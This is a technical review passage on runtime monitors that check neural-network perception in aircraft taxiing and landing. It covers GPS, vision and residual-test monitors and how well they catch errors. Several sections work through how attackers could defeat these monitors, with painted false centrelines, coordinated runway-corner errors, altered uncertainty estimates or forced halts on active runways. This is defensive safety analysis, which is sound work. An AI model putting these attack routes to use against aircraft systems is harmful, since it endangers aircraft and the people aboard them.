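The resets are needed because errors accumulate when a monitor adds up measurements. If the starting value is wrong by *e*₀ and the measured sideways velocity is wrong by a constant *b*, the GPS monitor's error after a time *t* is *e*₀ + *bt*. With *b* = 0.05 m/s, that adds 3 m in a minute. A constant error *c* in the measured acceleration adds ½*ct*², so an inertial monitor with an error of 0.01 m/s² would drift a further 18 m in a minute. The vision monitor does not drift in this way, and its fixes keep the GPS estimate usable. However, the starting error *e*₀ carries over into the next monitor.

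A *monitor selector* continually chooses the monitor that reports the highest confidence, rather than having the three vote. Cofer says the purpose of using diverse monitors is availability, so that if one drops out, another can replace it. This protects less against an attacker than a majority vote would, because the attacker only has to falsify the estimate in use. Jamming a better monitor can also make the selector switch to a worse one.

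### NORMAL, SLOW and HALT

A *contingency manager* uses the selected estimate to issue one of three commands. NORMAL leaves the network steering at ordinary taxi speed, SLOW reduces the speed, and HALT stops the aircraft. The manager commands NORMAL close to the centreline, SLOW further out, and HALT further still. It also commands SLOW or HALT if the aircraft would stop too far from the centreline if it braked now, even if its present position is acceptable.

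For an aircraft at distance *d* from the centreline, with its nose turned outwards by an angle *θ* and a stopping distance *s*, the predicted position is roughly

*d* + *s* sin *θ*,

if it brakes in a straight line. The taxiing aircraft in the earlier examples needs 32 m to stop from 10 m/s, including delays. If it is 3 m to the right of the line and points 10° further right, it will stop 8.6 m from the line. At 5 m/s it needs less than 10 m to stop and ends up 4.7 m from the line. If the limit is 6 m, the slower aircraft can keep rolling while its steering recovers, but the faster one should have begun braking already.

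Slowing down therefore makes some stops unnecessary. Cofer adds that it gives the network time to improve its estimate and allows the monitor's uncertainty to fall. Slowing down also makes a false alarm less disruptive. An attacker who can push the estimate only slightly past the first limit delays the aircraft but doesn't stop it, and the network stays in control.

The extra time gained by slowing down helps less against a misleading mark on the ground. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s instead of 10 m/s still rolls over the full length of a 20 m mark, and the network processes twice as many bad images. The remaining benefit is a shorter stopping distance.

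A fourth monitor checks whether the current image resembles the network's training images. In this design, it mainly helps decide when the aircraft may return to normal operation after a temporary SLOW or HALT.

### What the team proved and tested

The team wrote formal specifications for the monitor selector and the contingency manager, then generated both components from them with a proof of correctness. It also modelled the whole architecture in AADL, a language for describing how a system's parts connect, and checked the model with AGREE, a tool that uses contracts. Under a contract, each part guarantees something about its output if its inputs meet stated assumptions. The team used another tool, Resolute, to assemble the safety argument.

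These proofs cover the manager's decisions but rely on assumptions about the measurements, so a false estimate can still make the manager command NORMAL while the aircraft rolls off the side.

The team used badly trained networks to produce unsafe behaviour for the tests. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 16:00. With the monitors connected, the system intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Another was trained only on afternoon images and ran at 12:00, and its predicted cross-track error led to SLOW and HALT commands. Cofer presents these as individual runs and gives no rate for missed errors or unnecessary stops. The runs are good evidence that the architecture can contain a large perception fault, but they don't show how often it would stop an aircraft that had no fault.

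The programme also ran a live exercise with a small test aircraft. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the assurance methods detected when the camera feed was noisy or obscured and stopped the aircraft until it could safely resume.

### Monitors derived from simulation

The Collins monitors need no knowledge of the network's weaknesses. Two later projects started from those weaknesses instead.

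Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, trained a monitor to predict when TaxiNet would go wrong. They ran 500 simulations and recorded the conditions in each and whether the aircraft kept mostly within 2.5 m of the centreline shortly afterwards. They learned a decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no questions, from these data. They advise against basing the monitor's predictions on the camera image or the network's output, because neither is reliable enough. Their first tree used the weather, the time of day and the starting position, and it raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, which matches the shadow problem.

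In many runs with this monitor, the aircraft still left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where a long stretch of black skid marks covered the white line. The researchers then added skid marks to the monitor's inputs. The new tree raised an alarm after ten time steps on the marks, and a stand-in for a human driver brought the aircraft back to the centre. The network regained control beyond the marks. Fremont and colleagues had earlier dropped a tyre mark from their tests because its effect was negligible, so the size and position of a mark seem to matter a great deal.

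Like the switching logic in S3A, such a monitor covers only dangers listed in advance, and the list did not include painted patterns. However, an attacker could not trigger the first tree by painting anything, because that tree uses no information from the ground. Torfah and colleagues also weighted the training towards false alarms to reduce dangerous misses.

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu at NASA, combines two tools. SYSAI runs a simulator repeatedly, concentrating on the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. R2U2 then checks rules derived from the results while the aircraft is operating. Their network was trained only on images from around 09:00. It performed acceptably only between about 09:00 and 13:00, with a limit of 40 feet (12 m) from the centreline, far looser than Boeing's 1.5 m.

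They also studied dirt on the lens. A dark spot did no harm in most parts of the image, but it could make the system fail if it was near the horizon or close to the front wheel. Their monitor therefore compares the position of an obstruction with a map of sensitive areas, so that it doesn't raise an alarm for every speck.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, extended this to 28 rules and a second network. One rule limits operation to between 09:00 and 14:30. Others require that the network's output doesn't freeze or jump about, and that an aircraft near the right edge doesn't keep pointing right for more than, say, ten seconds. The first network is better overall, but the second handles dirt better, so the monitor switches to the second when a spot appears in a critical place. Another rule limits how often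 the system may switch back and forth, a limit that F3269 only recommends.

These rules work best against faults that look abnormal. Many of them use the network's own output, so a false offset that grows slowly can satisfy the limits on freezing and jumping. An aircraft near the edge would pass the edge rule if the network placed it at the centre. Ten seconds is also long enough for an aircraft travelling at 5 m/s, with its nose 5° to the right, to move more than 4 m sideways before it breaks the rule. An attacker who can put a spot on the lens can also choose which network steers.

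*Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Pasareanu, 2024) describes a way to derive such rules from the safety requirement, which gives them a firmer basis than hand-picked thresholds. The method replaces the network with a simple abstract model, works out what conditions its outputs must satisfy for the aircraft to stay safe, and uses those conditions as a monitor.

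### Attacks on the taxiing network

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) searched for small image changes that would steer a simulated Cessna off a taxiway. The aircraft taxied at 5 m/s, and their network received one image a second, reduced to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. In 400 ordinary runs, the aircraft was never much more than 1 m from the centreline after 20 seconds.

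At each step, a verification tool calculated the change to the image that would move the steering command furthest in a given direction, without altering any cell by more than a set amount. A search algorithm chose the sequence of directions. It found no failure when changes were limited to 2.7% of the brightness range. At 2.8%, it found a sequence that took the aircraft 10 m from the centreline in 26 steps. At 4%, this took 11 steps, or about 55 m of taxiing. Because the search did not cover every sequence, the result at 2.7% does not prove safety.

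Random disturbances are less damaging. *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to every pixel of the images used by a similar system, with the aircraft starting 5 m from the line and 10° off course. After 100 m, the aircraft was not assured of being within 1 m of the centreline with 90% probability. This is poor steering, but much less serious than leaving the runway. The difference is consistent with the earlier point about errors held to one side.

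An attacker standing beside a taxiway cannot edit the reduced image directly, but a small bright mark could affect a cell as much as one that fills it, because Julian and colleagues compute each cell from the brightest 16 of its 256 pixels. *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (2022) describes more natural-looking changes, such as a centreline blurred as if by fog, that also made a taxiing controller perform worse. For cars, *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists a physical attack by Sato and colleagues, who altered the road surface to deceive a lane-centring system. None of the taxiing tests included the GPS, vision and inertial monitors, so they show how vulnerable the network is, but not how vulnerable the monitored system is.

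### A false line traced through the monitors

The following trace is an analysis of the published design with illustrative numbers. It does not report a test.

Suppose someone hides part of the centreline and paints a false line that branches off at about 3.4°. The network is likely to follow it. *VeriX* (2022), which identifies the parts of an image that a network's answer depends on, found that a taxiing network mainly used the centreline. The vision monitor runs different software on images from the same camera, so it too places the aircraft on the line. The image-resemblance monitor may also accept the picture, since the training images show a white line on a runway.

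The GPS monitor is the only one left. At 5 m/s the aircraft moves sideways by 0.3 m each second, and the GPS monitor measures this correctly. If nothing resets the monitor, it will report an error of 3 m after ten seconds, and the design defeats the attack because the contingency manager can slow or stop the aircraft.

If the vision monitor resets GPS once a second, however, each reset removes the 0.3 m that GPS has just measured. After 20 seconds the aircraft is 6 m from the true centreline, but all the available estimates are close to zero and the command is still NORMAL, which is a missed error. If GPS then fails, the inertial monitor starts from the same false position.

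A rule that rejects any reset larger than 2 m would not help, because no single reset exceeds 0.3 m. The outcome depends on how often resets occur and what would block one, which Cofer does not specify.

A designer could add up the corrections. Twenty in the same direction, totalling 6 m, would be suspicious, and He and colleagues already use sums of this kind to look for bias in other signals. The designer could also keep a second GPS estimate that the vision monitor never resets. With a drift of 0.05 m/s, this estimate would be off by only 1 m after 20 seconds, so the 6 m displacement would be easy to detect. A false line at 1° would be harder to detect, because the aircraft would take 69 seconds to move 6 m, and the estimate would have drifted 3.4 m in that time. But the attacker would have to paint about 340 m of runway without anyone noticing.

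The same weakness can arise by accident, because many runways have painted lines that curve away from the centreline towards the exits. Other designs can pass on errors too. The patent *Aircraft positioning on a taxiway* (2021) describes using a network's cross-track estimate to adjust a GPS position, so a deceived network could corrupt the reference directly, without a vision monitor in between.

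Resets do protect against attacks on GPS. A false satellite signal that adds 0.1 m/s of sideways velocity would shift the GPS estimate by 6 m in a minute, but a fix from the true centreline removes the error. Jamming GPS is more useful to an attacker who has also painted a false line, because the system then selects the vision monitor at once. Inside GNSS's *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications* recommends passive sensors such as cameras because they withstand radio interference. That does not protect against visual attacks if the camera is both the backup for GPS and the input to the network.

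### A forced stop on an active runway

An attacker can also try to stop an aircraft that is taxiing correctly. Suppose a false edge 5 m from the true centreline causes an error in the vision monitor but not in the network. The vision monitor reports that the aircraft is 5 m off course and resets GPS to match, and the manager commands HALT, which is a forced intervention. GPS cannot be used to detect the error because it now holds the same false position.

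HALT keeps the aircraft on the pavement, but an aircraft stopped on a runway can block arriving ones. An aircraft on approach at 70 m/s covers more than 4 km in a minute, and it has to go around if the stopped aircraft does not clear the runway in time. Cofer lists "minimize unnecessary stopping on runway" as a safety requirement alongside staying on the pavement.

A stopped aircraft may also be unable to recover on its own. Its camera keeps recording the same misleading patch, so the image-resemblance monitor gets no new evidence that would allow recovery. A GPS monitor that adds up velocity keeps its false position because the velocity is zero. An aircraft under SLOW, moving at 5 m/s, would roll past a 20 m patch in four seconds and get a fresh view. For a brief disturbance well inside the limits, SLOW is therefore more robust to attack and less disruptive than stopping.

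A pilot on board can look out of the window and taxi clear. Boeing (2025) describes tests at NASA's Ames Research Center in which a Cessna Caravan carried a pilot, a flight test director and two engineers, who confirmed each taxi instruction before carrying it out by hand or switching on the automatic system. An uncrewed aircraft has to wait for help. One fallback that He and colleagues suggest is to stop and contact a remote operator, who may be relying on the same camera.

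### Whether a monitor can be simpler than the network

Cofer asks whether designers can define monitors and a safe backup that are less complex to verify than the network. On the ground, the backup mostly meets this condition because braking is simple and well understood. Whether the monitors meet it depends on what counts as complexity.

The GPS monitor is easy to verify because it performs a short calculation on a few numbers, and engineers can state what it must do without mentioning pixels. Conventional vision software is also easier to verify than a network in one sense, because developers can trace each step of the code to a requirement. But someone still has to show that the software finds the centreline in all conditions, the same task that made the network hard to approve. The aircraft would have little need for the network if conventional software could do this fully.

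A monitor needs less precision than steering does. The vision monitor can also report low confidence, in which case the system can slow down or use another source. But it must not report a wrong position with high confidence. Designers can test how often this error happens by accident, but an attacker would use a false line to cause it deliberately.

Among the monitors derived from simulation, a small decision tree is easy to read, but its accuracy depends on whether the simulator included the conditions that matter. The 28 NASA rules are also individually simple, but many of their thresholds come from analysing two particular networks. If developers retrain a network, they may have to repeat the analysis and change the monitor. This removes much of the freedom to retrain, which ASTM counts among the main benefits of run-time assurance. A GPS monitor can stay the same because it checks the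 aircraft's position without using anything from the network.

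## A geometric consistency check on detected runway corners

Airports publish the position and dimensions of their runways, so a monitor can check a camera landing function without a second sensor. When a network reports where the four corners of a runway appear in an image, the monitor can test whether any aircraft position could produce that view. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), from Stanford University and A³ by Airbus, an Airbus company in California, describe such a monitor in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*.

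### From an image to a pose

The network works on a crop of 224 by 224 pixels that contains the runway. For each corner, it computes a coarse map of likely locations, converts the map into probabilities and takes the average position, which can locate the corner to a fraction of a pixel. It also outputs a standard deviation for each horizontal and vertical position. The training loss penalizes a large error less if the predicted standard deviation was large, but it also penalizes large standard deviations. The network therefore learns to output larger standard deviations for images on which it tends to be less accurate.

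A solver then finds the aircraft *pose* (position and attitude) from which the real corners would appear closest to the reported ones. It gives less weight to corners with a large standard deviation.

The researchers used 10,093 training and 1,261 validation images from LARD, a public collection of runway approach images. Three standard image networks had average corner errors of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 pixels. With a conventional output layer, the same networks had errors of 1.46, 2.50 and 10.59 pixels. All the models ran at 30 to 60 images a second on a consumer laptop. The researchers cropped each image to contain the whole runway, so these figures exclude errors from a detector that would have to find the runway first. They also call for further tests on real-world images.

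### The residual test

The monitor adapts *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (RAIM), a method from satellite navigation. A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can test whether all the signals are consistent with one position. According to *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019), RAIM also calculates the largest position errors that this test is not expected to detect, and early versions assumed in this calculation that at most one satellite was faulty.

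For the runway, the corner readings take the place of the satellite signals:

1. Fit a pose to the four reported corners.
2. Project the known runway corners back into the image from that pose.
3. Subtract the projected positions from the reported ones. The differences are the *residuals*.
4. Divide each residual by its predicted standard deviation, square the results and add them up.
5. Reject the whole set of corners if the sum exceeds a threshold.

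If the errors follow the predicted normal distributions, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. Four corners give eight readings, and the pose has six unknowns (three coordinates and three angles), which leaves two degrees of freedom. The threshold for a false-alarm probability *α* is then −2 ln *α*, which is 13.8 for one false alarm in a thousand images.

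The last line of the published algorithm appears to have the inequality the wrong way round. It calculates the chi-squared density at the observed sum and rejects the corners if the density is above a limit, which would throw out the best fits. In the paper's text, the system raises an alert when the sum exceeds the threshold. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, also rejects when the sum exceeds the threshold.

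Valentin and colleagues describe a failure, of a kind they call common, in which the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No pose fits both the correct near corners and the wrong far ones, so the residuals were large and the monitor rejected the result. The researchers then misplaced the far corners by 184 m in all the validation images. The sums for the unaltered predictions closely followed the theoretical curve, and the sums for the altered ones were clearly separate from them. The paper shows these results in a histogram but gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or breakdown by distance.

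### Errors that leave no residual

The test measures only whether the corners agree with one another, so an error that matches some other possible pose gets through. For small changes this takes a few lines of algebra. Let *z* be the list of readings, scaled so that each has a standard deviation of 1, and let *x* be the pose. A matrix *H* describes how each reading changes with each part of the pose, so that

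*z* = *Hx* + noise.

The best-fitting pose is *x̂* = *H*⁺*z*, where *H*⁺ = (*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ, and the residual is *r* = *z* − *Hx̂*. Now suppose an attacker adds the error *Hc*, which is the change that a pose shift of *c* would cause. Because *H*⁺*H* is the identity matrix, the fitted pose becomes

*H*⁺(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*,

and the residual becomes

*z* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂* = *r*.

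The pose has moved by *c* and the residual has not changed, so no threshold on the residual can detect the error. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) gives the same derivation for power grids, where operators use residuals to find bad meter readings. The problem does not depend on the linear approximation. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) found that false grid data can pass the residual check if they still obey the nonlinear equations of power flow.

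On an approach, an attacker would have to make the corners appear exactly where they would from, say, 30 m further left. The solver would then return that position with a perfect fit. The same thing can happen without an attack if the network detects a parallel runway of the same length and width instead.

The test cannot detect corner errors that together match a different pose of the aircraft. For example, a sideways shift of the aircraft moves the near corners further across the image than the far ones, and errors in that pattern leave no residual. Valentin and colleagues concede that their test gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated, and that perfectly correlated errors can be impossible to detect. Correlation alone does not make errors undetectable, however. If the two far corners always moved apart by equal amounts, their errors would be perfectly correlated but would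 still leave a residual.

An attacker needs to control only two of the four corners. The two correct corners supply four readings, too few to fix the six unknowns of the pose, so many poses fit them equally well. The attacker can choose one of these poses and place the other two corners to match. So with four corners, Bruvik and colleagues can monitor only single-corner faults.

### An example with one unknown

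A simpler case shows the difference between single and coordinated errors. Suppose the monitor uses only the horizontal position of each corner, measured with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, and the only unknown is a sideways offset common to all four. The best-fitting offset is the average of the four readings. That leaves three degrees of freedom, so the threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate is 16.27.

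If one corner is wrong by 8 pixels, the average moves by 2. The residuals are 6, −2, −2 and −2, and their squares add up to 48, so the monitor rejects the corners. If all four are wrong by 8 pixels in the same direction, the average moves by 8, every residual is 0, and the monitor accepts them.

In general, if *k* corners shift together by *e* pixels, the sum is *k*(4 − *k*)*e*²/4. Leaving out ordinary noise, this gives the following limits:

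| Corners shifted together | Shift that triggers rejection | Error in the offset at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 pixels | 1.2 pixels |
| 2 | 4.0 pixels | 2.0 pixels |
| 3 | 4.7 pixels | 3.5 pixels |
| 4 | none | no limit |

An attacker who wants an error to go undetected gains little by moving one corner, because the monitor rejects the estimate before the offset is wrong by much more than a pixel. However, an attacker can force an intervention by moving one corner about 4.7 pixels. The monitor then discards an estimate that was still nearly right, which may mean a go-around if it happens late in an approach.

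Satellite receivers can often exclude a faulty signal and continue with the rest. Bruvik and colleagues leave this step to future work, and four corners are too few for it in the full problem, which has six unknowns. Any three corners give six readings, so some pose fits them perfectly whichever corner is dropped. The monitor therefore cannot identify the faulty corner, and the aircraft loses the whole estimate when one corner is bad.

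### The full view of a runway

The example overstates the test's strength, because a full pose has five more unknowns that can absorb errors. Bruvik and colleagues simulated a runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, seen from 1 km before its start and 150 m up. The following figures are rough calculations for that view, with 1 pixel of noise and a threshold of 13.8.

The solver can fit almost any vertical position of the two runway ends by adjusting height and pitch, and almost any horizontal position by adjusting sideways position and heading. The near end's width then determines the distance, and its tilt determines the roll angle. This leaves mainly the far end's width and tilt to check the rest.

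A far end placed 184 m too close appears about 13 pixels too low in this image and 2.2 pixels too wide on each side. The solver compensates for the 13 pixels by estimating a height 2.4 m too low and changing the pitch slightly. Only the extra width remains, which adds about 10 to the sum, so the monitor would often accept the error. A shorter runway or a closer view would make the error easier to detect.

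An attacker could also correct the width. A false far end 670 m short of the real one and 42 m wide would leave almost no residual, and the fitted height would be 10 m too low. An aircraft steering by that height would fly 10 m too high and, on a 3° approach, touch down about 190 m past the intended point. A false end beyond the real one would be more dangerous because it would make the aircraft fly too low. However, the attacker would need markings or lights outside the runway.

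An attacker can force a rejection by moving one far corner sideways by about 5 pixels, or 3 m on the ground. The near corners are more useful for causing an error that goes undetected. If the network places one of them too far inwards, the error can reach about 70 pixels before the monitor rejects the detection. By then the estimated distance to the runway is wrong by more than 200 m.

### A bound on the error that remains

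The follow-up paper deals with undetected errors by calculating a *protection level*, a limit that the true position error should exceed only with a specified small probability. The system compares it with an *alert limit*, the largest error that is safe for the operation, and declares itself unavailable if the protection level is higher. For each part of the pose, the protection level is

*gλ* + *kσ*.

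Here *g* is the pose error per unit of residual for the worst single-corner fault, and *λ* is the largest residual, before noise, that the test can miss with the permitted probability. The second term accounts for ordinary noise, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the fitted value and *k* depends on the permitted risk.

With four corners, the protection level along the approach is over 400 m at 1 km from the runway and over 700 m at 2 km. Adding reference points along the runway edges, for a total of 30, reduces the protection level at 1 km to below 26 m. To make a false pose fit perfectly, an attacker must then generally control 28 points instead of two, although one displaced runway image would still move them all.

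These limits depend on which faults the designers include. Bruvik and colleagues note that the protection level is infinite if the faults are unrestricted. They assume that each corner fails independently with a probability of one in 10,000, but say that no calibrated fault statistics exist for such networks. Under that assumption, two or more corners would fail together about six times in 100 million, which is rare enough to ignore. But a misplaced far end, which Valentin and colleagues call a common failure, moves two corners at once, as would a false runway end painted by an attacker.

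### How far the corners can move

Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, searched for the camera roll (up to 10°) and image contrast (factors from 0.7 to 1.4) that most disturbed another runway-corner network and its pose solver. Within two seconds of computing per image, the search raised the median position error on 100 images to more than 1,000 m. The median error without these disturbances was about 200 m on a larger set of images.

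The search counted a missed runway as an error of 5,000 m, although a monitor would immediately detect the missing corners. The test included no residual check, so it doesn't show how many of the wrong positions would have passed one. It does show that changes in bank angle and lighting alone can make such a system fail. A standard gradient-based attack found fewer failures than random sampling, so a network's resistance to that attack is weak evidence that it is safe.

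Formal verification could prove a limit on how far the detected corners can move. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) proves limits on the combined movement of all the keypoints a network detects when part of the image changes. Combined limits suit this problem better than separate ones because a limit of 8 pixels on each corner would still allow all four to move 8 pixels together, the error that the residual test misses. The proofs cover only mixtures of an original image and a chosen set of altered versions.

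In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) instead train a network with a proven limit on its pose error. It works with flat objects of known shape, such as runway markings. The proof holds while the object is fully in view, the camera is within a specified range of poses, and the image differs from the ideal one by no more than a set amount. Attackers could get around the guarantee by changing the image by more than that amount.

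### Calibrated uncertainty under attack

A network's uncertainties are *calibrated* if its errors are as large and as frequent as it predicts. Valentin and colleagues call calibration crucial for reliable monitoring, and for ordinary images they are right. Their network was slightly overconfident, and they suggest increasing its standard deviations by about 20%. Without that correction, a threshold meant to give one false alarm in 1,000 images would give about eight. At 30 images a second, that means a false alarm every four seconds instead of every half minute, if the errors are independent.

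They also say that predicting slightly too much uncertainty is safer, because it keeps the test sensitive, though with more false alarms. This seems backwards. Larger standard deviations make the sum smaller, so the monitor raises fewer alarms and misses more faults, as they explain just before.

An attack on the image can change the uncertainties as well as the corners, because the same network estimates both from that image. Suppose that in the one-unknown example an attacker doubles all four standard deviations. The sum for a single 8-pixel error falls from 48 to 12, and the monitor accepts the corners. A protection level would offer some defence, because it would double too and might make the system declare itself unavailable. If the attacker doubles only the faulty corner's standard deviation, the monitor still accepts the corners, but the offset is wrong by only 0.6 pixels because the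 solver gives the faulty corner less weight.

An attacker who reduces the uncertainties can force an intervention without moving any corner. Halving all four uncertainties makes ordinary noise exceed the threshold in about one image in four.

Experiments outside aviation suggest such attacks are possible. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) altered images slightly to change the uncertainty of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The attacks could make the network uncertain about ordinary digits and more confident about letters, which it had never been trained on. Raising the uncertainty was easier than lowering it. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), attacks made an image classifier more confident in its wrong answers on most of 16 datasets. In both studies the attackers edited images directly,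 which is easier than placing a pattern on a runway.

Calibration can also fail without an attacker. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) added calibrated uncertainties to an Airbus runway-corner network. In fog at Charlotte airport, which differed from the training conditions, the network failed in several frames, and its predicted uncertainties did not consistently reflect this. The researchers call for additional safeguards, such as integrity checks at the navigation level or monitors that compare new images with the training data.

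They also suggest discarding very uncertain corners before fitting the position. This helps with ordinary errors, but it can remove the redundancy that a residual test needs. If an attacker makes one of four corners look uncertain and the system drops it, a full pose fits the other three perfectly, even if one of them is wrong.

For coordinated errors, calibration makes no difference. If all the residuals are zero, dividing them by better standard deviations still gives zero.

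### What independent information adds

The aircraft's attitude is the easiest independent measurement to obtain, since inertial sensors measure it without needing a view outside the aircraft. Bruvik and colleagues found that knowing the attitude reduces the protection level along the approach at 2 km from over 700 m to under 140 m. The protection levels for sideways position and height fall from between 24 and 52 m to about 2.5 m and 6 m.

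Known attitude would also expose the false runway end described above. The 10 m height error fits the image only if the pitch is also wrong by about 0.6°, and an inertial unit accurate to 0.1° would detect that. Knowing the attitude reduces the unknowns from six to three, so an attacker generally has to control three corners to leave no residual. But a copy of the whole runway 30 m to one side would still pass the check, because it requires no change of attitude.

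Detecting that copy requires separate position information, and success depends on how the monitor uses it. Suppose another source measures the offset in the one-unknown example with a standard deviation equivalent to 2 pixels, and an attacker shifts all four corners by 8 pixels. Without an attack, the difference between the corner average and the other source has a standard deviation of 2.06 pixels, so a difference of 8 pixels is 3.9 standard deviations. A direct comparison with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% rejects anything above 3.3 standard deviations, so it catches the attack.

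If the designer instead adds the other source to the residual test as a fifth reading, the sum is only 15.1, below the threshold of 18.5 for four degrees of freedom, so the monitor accepts the false position. The larger test is less sensitive to this error because it allows for noise in every combination of corners. A direct comparison before any sensor fusion is the better design here.

As with any comparison of two sources, an attacker can also force an intervention by shifting the other source, here by the equivalent of about 7 pixels. If that source is satellite navigation and someone jams it, an inertial unit still supplies attitude and a radio altimeter can check the height over level ground, but neither can correct an existing sideways error.

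## Three kinds of monitor on one runway detector

The corner network in the last section received images already cropped around the runway. In a complete landing system, another network has to find the runway first, and an error there spoils every later step. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a runway detector. Most of the researchers work at the French research laboratories LAAS-CNRS and ONERA or at the avionics maker Thales.

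Their detector is YOLOv5-n, a small, fast network that draws a box around the runway. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or drew the box too inaccurately. The area shared by the drawn and true boxes had to be at least 70% of the total area they covered. A box of the right size fails this test if it is 18% of its width too far to one side. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. (The paper also reports that the detector found 78.1% of the runways. With one runway per image, that would make at least 21.9% of the images wrong.)

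### What each monitor checks

The operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft is in the conditions the detector was designed for. Here that means an approach cone between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, up to 4° to either side, on a path between 2.2° and 3.8° steep, with limits on roll, pitch and yaw. The monitor does not use the image. On a real aircraft it would need satellite and inertial data, but in the test it had the exact positions from which the images were generated, so the results include no sensor error. The intended conditions also include clear daylight, but the monitor could not check the weather because the dataset does not record it.

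The training-data monitor checks whether the image resembles those the detector learned from. It computes the image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges. If any of the four is outside its usual range in the training data, the monitor rejects the image.

The internal monitor checks the values in the network's last layer that produced each detection. The researchers recorded these values for correct detections in training, sorted them into groups and set upper and lower limits for each group. The monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside every group's limits. Dario and colleagues put every check on a network's internal values or outputs into this class, so the class would include the geometric residual test of Valentin and colleagues.

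In the machine-learning literature, these are monitors for the operational design domain (ODD), out-of-distribution (OOD) data and data outside the model's scope (OMS). Many methods presented as OOD detectors use the network's internal values. Dario and colleagues count those as OMS monitors, because either a strange image or the network's error on an ordinary one could trigger an alarm.

### Safety gained and availability lost

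Dario and colleagues score each monitor with three numbers, all of them shares of the whole set of images:

- *Safety gain* is the share on which the detector was wrong and the monitor rejected the image.
- *Residual hazard* is the share on which the detector was wrong and the monitor accepted the image.
- *Availability cost* is the share on which the detector was right and the monitor rejected the image.

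Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's error rate. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Training data | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Internal | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
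| Operating conditions and internal | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the residual hazard falls by almost half. But the monitors also reject 39% of the images that the detector handled correctly, and Dario and colleagues judge the resulting availability too low for safety-critical systems.

The last column is even less encouraging. When all three monitors accept an image, the detector is wrong 17.7% of the time, compared with 20.2% with no monitor. Most of the fall in residual hazard comes from using fewer images. Together, the three monitors reject 40.8% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have given a safety gain of 0.082, not far below the actual 0.097. The training-data monitor does barely better than random rejection, with a gain of 0.041 against 0.039. Only the internal monitor clearly picks out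 errors, at nearly twice the random rate.

Dario and colleagues regard the monitors as complementary because their combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, since the same would be true of three monitors that rejected images at random and independently of each other.

Results will probably be better in service. The operating-conditions monitor is meant to enforce limits, and an aircraft outside the approach cone shouldn't use the detector even if it works there. An aircraft on a normal approach would rarely be outside the cone, so this monitor would reduce availability by much less than 0.159. Some errors are also easy to notice. If the detector finds no runway, the landing system has no position to follow, so the failure is obvious without a monitor, but the image still adds to the residual hazard.

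The images, which come from the LARD dataset that Valentin and colleagues also used, may be unrepresentative. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) report in *LARD 2.0*, a successor to that dataset, that the first version sampled some unrealistic landing positions and covered only single-runway airports, while airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial traffic. The error and rejection rates could therefore be quite different on real approaches.

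### Good images rejected in noise and fog

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the test images with extra brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random pixel noise, each at three strengths. They left out the operating-conditions monitor because the aircraft's position had not changed. The table shows some of the results as percentages of the images the detector got right and of those it got wrong.

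| Degradation | Detector right | Training-data monitor rejects (right / wrong images) | Internal monitor rejects (right / wrong images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 68% | 99.7% / 100% | 17% / 12% |
| Severe noise | 18% | 100% / 100% | 46% / 6% |
| Mild brightening | 72% | 80% / 85% | 12% / 23% |
| Dense fog | 71% | 94% / 96% | 13% / 27% |
| Medium frosted blur | 61% | 22% / 16% | 18% / 16% |

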